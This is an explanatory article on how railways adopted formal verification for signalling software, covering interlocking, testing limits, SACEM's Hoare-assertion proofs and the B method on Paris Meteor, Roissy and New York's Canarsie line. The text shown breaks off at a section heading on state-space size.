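# How formal verification entered railway signalling, and what it implies for proofs about AI systems

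## What does railway signalling prevent, and what is a formal proof of it?

Railway signalling is the equipment that keeps trains apart, holds the track in position beneath them and limits their speed. Since the late 1980s, some railways and metros have relied on formal verification for its software. Formal verification means showing, by mathematical proof or exhaustive search, that a model or program has a stated property in every case the model allows. For a metro, the property might be that no two trains ever have permission to enter the same stretch of track. Researchers have since proposed proofs of this kind for AI systems, and railways have decades of experience with what such proofs achieve and what they leave out.

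Trains need signalling because they can take a long distance to stop and their drivers cannot steer. The friction between a steel wheel and a steel rail is on average about an eighth of what a road vehicle has (Pachl, 2021, *Railway Signalling Principles*), so a train may need far more distance to stop than its driver can see. Movable rails called points determine which way the train goes at each junction. A train can therefore hit another train, derail on unlocked points, or run too fast for the track. According to *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026), the French company CLEARSY modelled the signalling of New York's Flushing Line and proved that these three hazards were absent from the model.

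Two kinds of equipment deal with these hazards. Interlocking prevents conflicting routes from being available at the same time and keeps signals at stop until the points are locked. Automatic train protection (ATP) computes how far and how fast a train may go, and brakes it if it exceeds either limit. Many metros combine the two in communications-based train control (CBTC), in which trains report their position and receive movement limits by radio. Interlocking is much older than ATP. Ter Beek and colleagues date the first mechanical systems to 1843, relay systems to 1929 and computer-based ones to 1978.

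### One train through a junction

Pachl works through a small junction where a single line, C, leaves a double line. The junction has five sets of points and twelve possible routes. A control table has one row for each route, listing the position each set of points must take and the other routes that must stay closed meanwhile.

For example, a train standing at signal 11, on the first track of the double line, and bound for C has to cross to the second track and then branch off. The table row for this route requires points 1 and 2 to be in their normal position and points 3, 4 and 5 to be reversed. It also excludes all eleven other routes, because this path cuts across the whole junction.

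A signaller requests the route. The interlocking checks that no conflicting route is active, moves the points and locks them. To lock them, its internal logic blocks any further command to the points, and a mechanical device grips the rails so that they cannot shift under the wheels. The interlocking also checks that vehicles on converging tracks cannot roll into the train's path, and that the track ahead is clear. One common detector is the track circuit, which runs a current through the two rails of a section. A train's axles short-circuit it, and the detector registers the section as occupied. Signal 11 clears only when all these conditions hold. The points then stay locked until the train has passed over them or has come to a safe stop, even if the signaller cancels the route.

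Automatic train protection (ATP) forces the driver to obey the signal, which nothing described so far does. In a simple version, a transponder on the track at the start of the braking distance sends the on-board computer the state of the signal ahead. If the signal is at stop, the computer calculates a braking curve, which gives the highest permissible speed at each point of the approach, and applies the brakes if the train exceeds it. The computer enforces speed limits in the same way, including any lower limit through the diverging points. More advanced systems send the limits continuously.

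The two families depend on each other. Even a perfect ATP system will let a train run to the end of its permission, so if a faulty interlocking gave that permission wrongly, the train may collide with another one before it gets there.

### Why engineers trusted relays

For most of the second half of the twentieth century, relays performed the interlocking. A relay is a switch operated by an electromagnet. Current in a coil pulls up a piece of iron, the armature, which closes one set of contacts and opens another. When the current stops, the armature drops under its own weight or the force of a spring.

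Engineers arranged the circuits so that a clear signal needed current and a dropped relay meant stop. A broken wire, a dead battery or a burnt-out coil therefore caused a red signal and a delayed train. The track circuit follows the same principle, so any interruption of the current makes the section appear occupied. *Fail Safe* describes the same principle in the semaphore signals of mechanical railways, whose arms returned to the danger position by gravity.

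A relay can fail to drop after its current has gone, for example because its contacts have welded together. *Use of Signalling Relays* (2018), a technical report by the international union of railways (UIC), describes two ways to handle this. Type N relays have a heavy armature and contacts of materials such as carbon or silver, which practically cannot weld, so engineers may assume that these relays will drop. Type C relays might weld, so the designer adds a contact in the next circuit that closes only if the relay has dropped. A stuck relay then blocks the next operation. In both types, a mechanical link prevents the normally open and normally closed contacts from being closed at the same time. Engineers also had failure rates for the different ways a relay could fail, which UIC counts among the advantages of relays because they allow precise calculation.

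A track circuit can still show an occupied section as clear if heavy rust on the rails insulates the train's wheels. Railways knew this and wrote rules to manage the risk. Under a typical rule given by Pachl, at least one train a day must run over each section, and if none has, the next must proceed on sight unless staff can check the section by other means. Railways trusted relays because each physical failure on a known list had a safe outcome or a known countermeasure. That trust did not extend to mistakes in the circuit diagram, which would make an interlocking consistently do the wrong thing even if every relay worked.

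Software faults are all design mistakes. As Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, programs do not wear out or break. Their faults are there from the first day and take effect when an input triggers them. Software also has no equivalent of the gravity that drops a relay to its safe position, since a memory cell can hold the value for "clear" as easily as the value for "stop". Engineers can catch many hardware faults by running two computers side by side and stopping the trains if their outputs differ, but two copies of the same wrong program will give the same wrong answer.

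A programmer also cannot build in a safety margin the way a bridge designer does. A bridge that can hold twice the expected load will hold the expected load. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observe that software generally lacks this continuity, because it fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than when some measurable stress gets too high. They also reject the suggestion to go back to hardware, because hardware that performs an equally complicated function may be just as hard to check.

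### How safe is safe enough, and why testing cannot show it

Signalling engineers assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, which sets how often it may fail dangerously. For SIL 4, the strictest, the tolerable rate is at least 10⁻⁹ and below 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for each function. Each level down allows a rate ten times higher, so the limit for SIL 1 is 10⁻⁵. A single unit at the upper limit of SIL 4 would fail dangerously about once in 11,000 years.

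The European standards count only random failures, such as a component burning out, towards these numerical targets. They treat design errors as unquantifiable and require a strict development process instead. In *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, Short (2019) accepts that nobody can predict the rate of design errors, but argues that a railway which buys a SIL 4 system may reasonably expect the figure to hold for all dangerous failures, whatever their cause.

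A supplier would need too long to establish this figure by testing the software. If a program fails dangerously at a constant rate λ, the chance that it runs for t hours without such a failure is e^(−λt). To rule out a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour or worse with 95% confidence, that chance has to fall to 5%, which takes about 3 × 10⁸ hours, or 34,000 years, without a dangerous failure. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 34 years. The test conditions would also have to match real service, and the program could not be changed during the test, because any correction might introduce a new fault.

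Littlewood and Strigini argue that someone who has watched a program run for t hours without failure, and has no other evidence, can give only even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. Strong prior evidence would improve those odds, but it has to come from outside the test.

Service experience helps more than testing because there are so many trains. Short added up the operating hours of four types of computer interlocking and one family of on-board units, and found about 7.1 × 10⁸ hours with no known accident caused by their failure. Assuming one accident, to be cautious, gives a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. But most dangerous failures do not end in an accident, and railways rarely publish them. Short therefore used British figures on trains that pass a stop signal, where about one potentially dangerous case in 500 led to an accident. With that ratio, the rate of dangerous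 failures could be between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is the band for SIL 2. Adding guesses for equipment with no published numbers brings the estimate to about 10⁻⁸, at the edge of SIL 4. Thirty years of operation are therefore compatible with the target but do not yet establish it, and this evidence comes too late to help decide whether to open a line.

### What a formal proof is

A proof covers all of a program's possible inputs, while a test covers only some. *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*, Bonvoisin's presentation of the Paris transport operator's experience, lists this as one advantage. To write a proof, engineers need a model and a specification. The model is an exact mathematical description of the system's possible states and the steps between them. The specification is an equally exact statement of what the system must do or must never do. Many safety specifications are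 invariants, which are statements that must be true in every state the system can reach.

The junction's control table is enough for a small example. The model has one rule: when a signaller requests a route, the interlocking looks up that route's row and grants the request if none of the routes in the row is active. The signaller can also cancel a route. The invariant is that no active route appears in the row of another active route.

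Theorem proving establishes such a statement by logical deduction, with software that checks each step. At the start no route is active, so the invariant holds. Cancelling a route cannot create a conflict. The remaining case is granting a new route, r, while some route s is active. The rule guarantees that s is not in the row of r. The invariant also requires that r is not in the row of s, but this does not follow. The proof gets stuck here because it needs the further assumption that conflicts in the table are mutual. With that assumption, the proof works for a junction of any size, because it does not depend on the number of routes. Theorem provers can handle very large and even infinite systems in this way, but they need a user with deep knowledge to organise the proof (ter Beek, 2025, *Models for formal methods and tools*). The B method, which Paris adopted for its train controllers,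 belongs to this tradition.

Model checking uses search instead of deduction. A program examines every state the model can reach and, if one violates the property, reports the steps that lead to it. Twelve routes, each active or not, give at most 4,096 combinations, which a computer can check easily. The search would find an error in the table as Pachl prints it, where the row for route 12-A1 excludes a route "11-A1" that does not exist. This is evidently a misprint for 11-B1, which runs along the same track in the opposite direction. If 11-B1 is active and a signaller requests 12-A1, the rule grants it. Both routes need the points in the same position, so the point locks do not prevent the conflict, and two trains have permission to run towards each other. A tester who requested the routes only in the other order would miss the error, because the interlocking correctly rejects 11-B1 when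 12-A1 is active. Model checking gets harder as the number of possible states grows. Adding the positions of five sets of points and the occupancy of, say, ten track sections raises the upper limit from 4,096 to about 134 million, and a large station can have too many states for any computer's memory unless engineers simplify the model.

Every proof by either technique depends on a model and its assumptions. Once the misprint is corrected, the invariant holds, so no two active routes conflict according to the table. If the table's author had forgotten the conflict in both rows, the invariant would still hold, but the trains could collide. The model also omits rust and the possibility that points lie in a different position from the one their detector reports. Littlewood and Strigini regard such mismatches between model and reality as a more fundamental problem than errors in the proofs themselves,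 which better techniques can reduce. A proof concerns a formal description of the product and its surroundings, so somebody still has to establish by other means that the description fits the railway.

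## Why did Paris begin to prove its signalling software?

RER line A, a regional express line across Paris, was the most overloaded in the city. Its drivers followed trackside signals that allowed a train every two and a half minutes, or 24 an hour. Cutting the interval to two minutes would allow 30 and save Paris from having to build another line. *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) gives the fullest account of what followed. It draws on interviews in 1992 with the lead supplier and RATP, the Paris transport operator.

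RATP and the national railway, SNCF, concluded that the shorter interval needed microprocessors. The result was SACEM, a French abbreviation for "driving, operation and maintenance aid system". Its core was automatic train protection (ATP), run by a computer on each train.

GEC Alsthom led the development of SACEM, working with Matra Transport and CSEE. The companies started in earnest in 1982, had a prototype by the end of 1985 and finished testing the real system in March 1986. RATP then studied it for about 18 months before approving it. Trains began using SACEM in August 1988 at the old interval, and began running every two minutes in May 1989. Capacity rose by almost 20%, according to *Method B for the specification and realization of proven software* (Valancogne, 2012).

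### Approval without a procedure

No earlier French railway system had given software a safety-critical role. *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems* (Dehbonei and Mejia, 1994), a paper from GEC Alsthom, says that railways had fully mastered the safety procedures for electronic and electromechanical equipment but had nothing similar for computers. RATP was responsible for certifying its own trains but had never run a computer control system, so it relied on a special ten-person committee with members from RATP, SNCF, the French civil aviation authority and research institutions.

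To guard against hardware faults, the suppliers developed a "coded processor", which attaches an arithmetic code to each variable and forces the outputs to their safe state if the codes stop matching (Dolle 2007). This ensures that the computer executes the source code correctly, but does not protect against design mistakes in the code.

To look for such mistakes, RATP's validation team devised 600 operating scenarios and ran simulations, laboratory tests and track tests. The team found many anomalies in the specification, mostly in how the system should behave after some of its equipment had failed. Bonvoisin reports that tests on site still revealed unsafe behaviour after the validation stage had ended. Software experts, writing proofs by hand, found and corrected safety faults that the test campaigns had missed.

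### Proving the code with Hoare assertions

The engineers based their proof on a technique from a 1969 paper by the British computer scientist Tony Hoare. They attached two statements to each procedure, which is a named piece of program that other pieces can call. The precondition must be true when the procedure starts, and the postcondition must be true when it ends. The proof has to show that whenever the precondition is true at the start, the code makes the postcondition true at the end.

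Dehbonei and Mejia give a typical safety requirement: if a train's speed exceeds the current limit, the emergency brake must come on. A three-line procedure for it, invented here for illustration, could look like this:

```
Precondition:   speed and limit are whole numbers from 0 to 500
1   margin := limit - speed
2   IF margin < 0 THEN brake := TRUE
3   ELSE brake := FALSE
Postcondition:  if speed > limit, then brake = TRUE
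```

The proof works backwards from the postcondition, replacing each variable with the value the code gives it. If line 2 sets the brake to TRUE, the postcondition holds. If line 3 sets it to FALSE, the postcondition holds only if the speed is not above the limit. Line 3 runs only when the margin, which is the limit minus the speed, is zero or more, so the speed cannot be above the limit. This short argument covers all 251,001 combinations of speed and limit.

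The precondition keeps the margin between −500 and 500, so the subtraction cannot produce a number too large for the computer to store. Any procedure that calls this one must first make the precondition true, and the caller's proof can then rely on the postcondition. Engineers can therefore prove a large program one procedure at a time.

GEC Alsthom wrote the assertions by hand and later built a tool to carry out the substitutions. The person verifying a procedure had not helped design it and worked from its detailed specification and code. The company told Craigen and colleagues that the method was very cumbersome but good at finding bugs, some of them safety-critical.

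### Checking the assertions

A Hoare proof can show that a program meets its postcondition, but not that the postcondition is the right one. Suppose the programmer of the braking example had wrongly allowed a tolerance of 5 km/h and written "margin < −5" in line 2. A verifier who inferred the program's purpose from the code might then write the postcondition "if speed > limit + 5, then brake = TRUE". The proof would succeed, and trains could run up to 5 km/h over the limit without braking.

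RATP worried about this kind of copying from the code into its own validation. The engineers also had three sets of proved software by then, but did not know whether they were consistent with one another. According to Dehbonei and Mejia, the certifying authorities asked for an extra step, verifying the postconditions themselves. RATP said its aim was to "validate the validation".

The engineers knew of no earlier proof on this scale and had to invent a process. A team of ten, some of them from RATP and SNCF, wrote a new formal specification of the safety-critical modules, starting from the top and adding detail step by step. They used the notation of the B method, which the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial had devised. Meanwhile, others started from the Hoare assertions on individual procedures and worked upwards to more general statements. Where the two efforts met, the engineers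 compared what the specification required with what they had proved about the code. They had no B tools, and Dolle reports that they made this comparison by hand, with mathematical proofs. Dehbonei and Mejia judged the postconditions from the specification more adequate and more complete than the original ones.

The engineers knew the proof had limits. It covered the main functions but did not extend to the highest-level description of the system. B could not express real-time constraints, such as how quickly the computer must respond, so RATP relied on simulation for these.

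### Was SACEM developed in B?

SACEM's programmers wrote their code conventionally, in the language Modula-2, and the specification in B came afterwards. To develop a program in B, engineers instead start from an abstract specification, refine it into code and prove each step. Craigen and colleagues state that formal methods affected only the verification of SACEM and not its design. Writers on formal methods nevertheless often present SACEM as the first system developed with B. For example, ter Beek and colleagues describe it as early adoption of the method, although they also date the introduction of B to the early 1990s, after SACEM was in service.

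In 1993, Alstom produced the first train speed control systems with software developed in B, according to *A note on Jean-Raymond Abrial (1938–2025)* (Bowen and Habrias, 2025). Customers included RATP, SNCF and the Calcutta and Cairo metros.

The specification was written after the code, but sources disagree about whether it was in B or in Z, an earlier language whose design Abrial had initiated. Bonvoisin, an RATP engineer, writes that Abrial and RATP re-modelled the finished code in Z. GEC Alsthom's engineers called the notation B within a few years of doing the work, so B is probably right.

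### Size, effort and errors

Craigen and colleagues report that SACEM had 15,000 lines of Modula-2, of which about 9,000 were safety-critical and were formally verified. RATP's engineers later gave much larger figures. Blanc and Ordioni's *HLL Tutorial by RATP* (2019) gives about 60,000 lines, and Bonvoisin's presentation gives more. They may have counted differently, for example by including several versions. The smaller figure dates from closer to the time of the project, and people from the project reviewed the draft in which it appeared.

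The prototype took 170,000 hours of work and the commercial system another 145,000. Formal methods accounted for 120,000 hours, which is about 75 years of work for one person, or 13 hours for each verified line. GEC Alsthom also gave a breakdown of the effort:

| Activity | Share of effort |
|---|---|
| Formal proof | 32.4% |
| Functional testing | 25.9% |
| Writing the specification again | 21.6% |
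| Module testing | 20.1% |

Proof and the new specification therefore took slightly more than half of this effort. They did not replace any of the testing, and the company reported no savings there.

Published counts of the errors differ. Craigen and colleagues report that the new specification revealed 15 to 20 "differences", and Dolle says the whole formal validation found about twenty design errors. Bonvoisin describes about 20 unsafe scenarios, while Blanc and Ordioni report "more than 10". Dmitrieva (2014), in *Formal methods for Safety Assessment of Critical Software at RATP*, counts 10 unsafe bugs that the test-based process had not found. A difference between specification and code need not be dangerous, so perhaps only half of the twenty or so errors were. The Hoare proofs had already found other bugs, but none of these authors says how many. Even by the lowest count, the software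 still had ten dangerous faults after passing its tests.

### Which causes have evidence behind them?

Line A got computers because of a well-documented shortage of capacity. That shortage doesn't explain why anyone proved the software, because RATP could have approved SACEM based on its tests alone.

There is better evidence that the lack of an established approval procedure was a reason. In its written answer to the 1992 survey, GEC Alsthom said it chose formal methods to make the validation of the software more credible, in the first French system of its kind. An established procedure would have specified what evidence was enough. Without one, the supplier had to persuade RATP and a committee of experts, who could keep asking for more.

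The failures of testing are also documented, but the sources disagree about when they influenced the choice of proof. In Bonvoisin's account, RATP turned to proof after the unsafe behaviour on site. But Pierre Chapront, deputy technical director for signalling at GEC Alsthom, said in 1992 that he had chosen proof himself. He was worried about the amount of new software and knew that nobody could test it exhaustively. Around 1980 he began to read the research literature, where he found Hoare's assertions. If both men are right, the supplier planned its Hoare proofs from early on, and the trouble on site led RATP to insist on the new specification. That order is plausible, but no source confirms it. Bonvoisin wrote his account in 2016, 28 years after SACEM entered service, as head of an RATP division that promotes formal proof.

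We can mostly only infer what part RATP's own expertise played. RATP certified its own equipment, and some of its staff joined the team that wrote the specification in B, so it could question the supplier's proofs in detail. An operator that left approval to others might not have noticed that a postcondition could repeat a mistake in the code. But much of this expertise came from the project itself. RATP was sceptical of formal methods at the start and had to train ten people to monitor projects that used them. Blanc and Ordioni trace its laboratory for assessing safety-critical software back to SACEM. RATP certainly had the authority to withhold approval before the project began, and it was willing to spend 18 months on the question.

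Craigen and colleagues think the new specification may have been a turning point, because without a workable compromise the companies might have given up formal methods or struggled on with Hoare assertions at growing cost. Instead, the engineers decided they had used the right kind of mathematics too late. Dolle reports that proving finished software had been very expensive for RATP, and GEC Alsthom thought it could be more efficient to refine a specification into code during development. The company adopted B for the safety-critical functions of its next projects. RATP helped pay for industrial B tools, then required Matra to use the method for Meteor, the driverless metro line that opened in 1998.

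## How does the B method build a proved train controller?

Engineers using B start with an ordinary document describing what the software must do, then rewrite it as an abstract mathematical model. In a process called refinement, they replace the model's mathematical notions with ones a computer can handle. They prove each step and continue until a tool can translate the result into a programming language.

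### A specification with an invariant

The basic unit of a B model is the abstract machine, which has state variables, an invariant, and operations that change the state. The following invented example keeps two trains apart. The front of the rear train is at a, the back of the train ahead is at b, and m is the safety margin between them. All values are non-negative whole numbers of metres, and the notation is slightly simplified.

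```
MACHINE         Spacing
CONSTANT        m = 50
VARIABLES       a, b
INVARIANT       a + m ≤ b
INITIALISATION  a := 0,  b := 100
OPERATIONS
  request(d):      EITHER refuse
                   OR, if a + d + m ≤ b, grant and set a := a + d
  ahead_moves(e):  b := b + e
```

The first operation handles a request to advance by d metres. The controller may always refuse the request, and may grant it only if the full margin will remain afterwards. The second operation describes the train ahead moving away by e metres.

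Meteor's software has a similar task on a larger scale. A computer beside the track sends each automatic train a "target", a physical point on the line that the train must not pass (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000, *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software*).

### Proof obligations

A tool called Atelier B reads the machine and generates its proof obligations, each a logical statement that someone must prove before the engineers can accept the step. One obligation is that the invariant holds in the starting state, which it does because 0 + 50 ≤ 100. The others concern the operations. The general rule, which Abrial gives in *Formal Methods*, is to assume that the invariant and the operation's condition hold beforehand and prove that the invariant still holds afterwards.

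To obtain the statement to prove, the tool replaces each variable in the invariant with its new value, much as SACEM's verifiers did with their postconditions. Granting a request changes a to a + d, which gives this obligation:

```
Assume   a + m ≤ b            the invariant before the move
         a + d + m ≤ b        the condition for granting the request
Prove    (a + d) + m ≤ b      the invariant after the move
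```

The statement to prove is the same as the second assumption, so the proof is finished. A refusal changes nothing, so it cannot break the invariant. When the train ahead moves, the engineers have to prove a + m ≤ b + e from a + m ≤ b, which follows because e is not negative. The invariant holds at the start and every operation preserves it, so it holds after any sequence of moves.

Suppose a programmer forgets the margin and grants a request whenever a + d ≤ b. The assumptions are then a + m ≤ b and a + d ≤ b, which do not imply a + d + m ≤ b. With a = 0, b = 100, m = 50 and d = 100, both assumptions are true, since 50 ≤ 100 and 100 ≤ 100. But the statement to prove becomes 150 ≤ 100, which is false, and the rear train would advance until it touched the train ahead.

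A test could easily miss this mistake, because from the same starting state the correct and faulty conditions give different answers only for requests between 51 and 100 metres. With the faulty condition, a proof attempt cannot succeed, but the prover may not show why. It leaves the obligation open, and an engineer has to find out whether the statement is false or just too hard for the tool to prove.

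### Refining the position

The program on the train cannot use a, because it does not know exactly where the train is. It has only f, a measured front position, to which the engineers add enough allowance for error that the real front should never be further along the track. The next version of the machine replaces a with f and adds a linking condition, a ≤ f, that connects the two versions:

```
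VARIABLES          f, b
LINKING CONDITION  a ≤ f
  request(d):      IF f + d + m ≤ b THEN grant and set f := f + d
                   ELSE refuse
```

The engineers now have to prove that the new version never does anything the old one forbids. Whenever it grants a request, the original condition must also hold:

```
Assume   a ≤ f
         f + d + m ≤ b
Prove    a + d + m ≤ b
```

Adding d + m to both sides of a ≤ f gives a + d + m ≤ f + d + m. By the second assumption, f + d + m ≤ b, so a + d + m ≤ b. The linking condition still holds after the move because a ≤ f implies a + d ≤ f + d. The spacing invariant therefore holds for the new version without being proved again. The proof covers the real train only if f is at least a when the program starts.

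If the real front is at 0 and the measured front is at 10, the new version refuses an advance of 45 metres, because 10 + 45 + 50 is more than 100. The original condition would have permitted it. The specification had to let the controller refuse some safe requests, because if it had required the controller to grant them all, the version with f would not be a valid refinement.

That freedom has a drawback. A controller that refused every request would also satisfy this specification, since it would be safe even though no train would ever move. To exclude such a controller, engineers must specify or test that trains also get permission when they should.

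### From sets to Ada

Computers handle whole numbers easily, but real abstract models also contain sets and relations. These keep the model short, which makes it easier to compare with the original document. In the software for the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport near Paris, one variable is the set of occupied blocks (sections of track). *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project* (Badeau and Amelot, 2005) shows how a single line of the model adds blocks to this set based on the detectors.

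Instead of the set, the program stores a table with a TRUE or FALSE entry for each block. The linking condition is that the set contains exactly those blocks whose entry is TRUE. A loop that visits the blocks one at a time can then replace the single line.

Engineers write the last version of each machine in B0, a restricted part of the B language that resembles ordinary programming. B0 has no sets and no quantified statements, which are statements about every member of a collection (Leuschel, 2024, *Programming in B*). It does have loops and instructions that run one after another, both of which B forbids in a specification.

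Dolle gives a small example of the step from sets to numbers. If any part of a train is in a forbidden zone, the train must apply its emergency brake. The abstract model treats the train and the zone as sets of positions, and the brake must be on exactly when the sets overlap. The program instead compares the end points of the train and the zone in a chain of seven cases. This produces eight proof obligations, one for each case and one for the possibility that no case applies.

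Dolle leaves the proof for the second case as an exercise, but the statement he prints is false. In that case, the program keeps the brake off if the front of the train is at or before the first position in the zone. If the front is exactly at that position, the train overlaps the zone and the brake should be on. Changing "at or before" to "before" corrects the program. The error may have been deliberate or a slip. A reader of the code can easily overlook a boundary error like this, but no sound prover would accept it.

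A tool then translates the B0 version into the programming language Ada. Siemens, which took over Matra's signalling business, uses two independent translators and runs the result on a coded processor like SACEM's. Engineers do not edit the Ada by hand.

Large programs need many machines. An implementation can call the operations of other machines, and its proof relies only on their specifications, so different people can develop and prove the parts separately. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical train protection program in which one top-level function runs every cycle and its implementation uses 55 other components. The whole model has 233 abstract machines and 213 implementations but only 46 intermediate refinements, so in most cases the engineers went directly from the specification to the program.

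Siemens does not use B for some safety-critical software, namely low-level input and output, configuration data files and the main loop that restarts the program in each cycle. B cannot express time limits directly, so to include them engineers assume that the program starts at fixed intervals, which the hardware has to guarantee.

### Meteor

Line 14 opened on 15 October 1998. Its control system had one computer for the whole line, others for its sections and one on each automatic train. Trains with drivers could run among the automatic ones. According to Abrial, about a third of the software was developed in B, and this part controlled the movement of trains and the opening of train and platform doors. It ran in each computer as a single uninterrupted task every 350 milliseconds.

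Dolle and Leuschel both call Meteor the first industrial use of B, although Alstom's 1993 systems came earlier. *The B Method*, a set of course slides, lists 60,000 lines of B and 10,000 proofs for KVB, Alstom's train protection system for the French national railway. Meteor was almost twice as large.

*B* (Pelhate, 2001), a presentation by the head of RATP's safety software workshop, gives Meteor's size as 1,150 components with about 115,000 lines of B. These components produced 27,800 proof obligations and about 86,000 lines of Ada. Abrial reports that engineers had to guide the prover through 8.1% of the obligations, or roughly 2,250. The prover completed the rest automatically.

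The course slides give slightly different counts of 107,000 lines of B, 29,000 proofs and 87,000 lines of Ada. Bonvoisin gives a much larger figure for the Ada, saying that B generated 150,000 lines. Boulanger and Gallardo, who worked on the validation, give the same total but explain that it includes data as well as the code generated from B, so 86,000 is the better figure for the code.

### The tests that remained

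Matra did no unit tests on the proved software. A unit test checks one small piece of a program against its detailed design, and the proofs already covered that check for every input. In Pelhate's description, development with B still includes integration tests, which check that the parts written in B work with the parts written in other ways, and validation tests, which check the finished software against its specification.

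Siemens later made it a rule to derive functional tests from the original document and never from the B model, so that if the model misinterpreted the document, the same error would not end up in the tests.

RATP also did its own validation, using different methods from Matra's. Its engineers used a separate modelling language to build 23 models of how individual safety functions should behave, and they listed properties that had to hold. One property, from Boulanger's later slides of the same title, is that a train may have a target only if it has the new equipment, is in automatic mode and has a known location. The engineers used the models to choose tests and to decide whether each result was correct. They ran more than 5,000 tests on real control computers connected to a simulator.

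This work produced 400 safety criticisms of the specifications, which refinement proofs take as given, and revealed 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software.

The 110 anomalies are harder to interpret. Lecomte, Servat and Pouzancre state in *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (2007) that nobody found any bugs after the proofs, whether during functional validation, integration, on-site testing or the line's first nine years of operation. All three worked for CLEARSY, which distributes Atelier B. RATP's engineers did the testing themselves, so their count deserves more weight, but it does not necessarily contradict the claim. They counted anomalies over three versions of three applications during development, and may have found many of them before the proofs were complete. Boulanger and Gallardo do not say how many were dangerous or how many were in code that Matra had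 already proved.

Matra reportedly corrected every safety-critical anomaly before releasing the latest version. The software was still at version 1.0 in 2007, and Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that it had never needed modification since the line opened. This evidence suggests that the released software has a very good record, but it doesn't show that the proofs alone would have achieved this, because RATP's validation was removing faults at the same time.

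RATP checked the configuration data separately. Matra's software was generic, and a tool generated the data for each computer from a description of the track and trains. The B proofs assumed that this data had certain properties. RATP's engineers wrote a tool that reconstructed the description from the generated data and compared it with the original. This comparison alone revealed "a great many errors". A second tool checked safety properties of the data, for instance that the track sections connect correctly, and found both real problems and some acceptable track layouts that nobody had planned for.

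### The Roissy shuttle and the Canarsie line

Siemens used B again for the Roissy shuttle, which opened in April 2007, and for New York's Canarsie line, where the new system entered service during 2006. Both projects were larger than Meteor, as figures from Abrial and Dolle show:

| | Meteor | Roissy shuttle | Canarsie line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 | about 270,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 | over 80,000 |
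| Obligations proved by hand | 8.1% | 3.3% | – |
| Lines of Ada | 86,000 | 158,000 | – |

"By hand" means an engineer guided the prover, which still checked each step. Engineers had to do this for about 1,400 obligations at Roissy. They also wrote 61 general proof recipes, which the tool applied wherever they fitted to prove another 2,000.

The Roissy engineers also used software for much of the refinement, which Meteor's engineers had done by hand. Badeau and Amelot report that the software wrote 118,000 of the model's lines, or 64%. The generated code was about 10% less efficient, which the company accepted because development became much cheaper.

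Dolle's slides *B in Large-Scale Projects* (2007) explain that automatic refinement works best when the abstract model already describes how to calculate each result. But any mistake in that calculation then passes into the Ada, and the refinement proof still succeeds. If the specification states only a condition that the result must satisfy, a wrong calculation will fail the proof. Lecomte and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the specification different from the implementation, so that engineers do not merely prove that one is a copy of the other. At Roissy, engineers could also catch mistakes in the abstract model by adding important safety properties to it and proving them, and by inspecting it against its documents.

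Siemens had adapted Roissy's requirements from those of an older shuttle at Chicago's O'Hare airport. Abrial reports that the changes caused problems in the documents, and that the engineers discovered these problems only when they developed the model.

CLEARSY's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms* reports about 322,000 lines of B and 75,000 proofs for Roissy, much higher figures than Badeau and Amelot give. CLEARSY, which wrote the software for Siemens, counts the software for two kinds of computer and includes comments in the lines of B. Badeau and Amelot describe only one control unit, so the totals probably cover different amounts of software.

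The Canarsie line was harder to equip because it was already running 24 hours a day. It was the first New York subway line with communications-based train control (CBTC), and according to Railway Gazette all its interlockings still used relays. Siemens used B for all the safety-critical calculations, including each train's position, movement limit, speed profile and emergency braking. It did not use B for the sensors' raw measurements, the radio or the ordinary control of the motors and service brakes.

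Trains with and without the new equipment shared the tracks. A train without it sends no position, so a track may be occupied even when no train reports by radio. Meteor's section computers had already handled this problem by combining position messages with track circuits, optical barriers and the previous state of each block to work out which blocks might contain a train of either kind. An abstract model for such a line has to include the trains that send no position, or its proof will cover only part of the traffic.

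Dolle considers Canarsie more complex than Meteor, even though Canarsie's trains have drivers. Its software continuously calculates speed and energy instead of relying on tables calculated in advance, as Meteor did. Its computers also load configuration data from separate files, whereas Meteor's data was part of the program. A tool derived about 75% of Canarsie's concrete model from the abstract one. Because the proofs connected the two models, the safety team had to compare less than half of the total model with the original specification.

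Safety-critical programs kept growing. *Interfacing Automatic Proof Agents in Atelier B* (2017) describes a train controller with about 500,000 lines of B and 300,000 lines of Ada. It had about 160,000 proof obligations, almost six times as many as Meteor.

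## How is a signalling system proved after it is built?

According to Bonvoisin, only two signalling suppliers, Alstom and Siemens, used the B method at the start of the 2000s. RATP could not make B a condition of its tenders, but it still wanted proofs from the other suppliers. Some of them worked in notations such as SCADE or Petri nets, which support automatic checks and code generation but not proof. RATP therefore let suppliers keep their own methods and proved properties of the finished product.

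Engineers first translate the program, or the circuit diagram of a relay interlocking, into a mathematical model. They add the safety properties and their assumptions about the surroundings, such as how trains move. A solver then searches for a situation that the system and the assumptions allow but a safety property forbids. Eriksson (2026), in *Why does it fail?*, expresses this search as one formula:

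```
P ∧ D ∧ ¬R        P: the system   D: the railway around it   R: the requirement
```

The symbols mean "and" and "not". If no assignment of values to the variables makes the formula true, the system meets the requirement in every case the model allows. An assignment that does make it true is a counterexample.

Relay circuits are easy to translate into logic because a relay is either up or down, and the circuit diagram shows which contacts must close before current reaches its coil. If the coil of signal relay S gets current only through a contact of lock relay L and a contact of track relay T, the model contains the equation S = L ∧ T. Ter Beek and colleagues describe tools that generate such models from the diagrams and derive the properties "no collision" and "no derailment" from the track layout.

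A proof of this kind covers less than a B development, which shows that the whole program matches its specification, because the solver checks only the properties that somebody has written down. But the people who write those properties need not work for the supplier, and all they need from it is access to the code.

### Too many states to search

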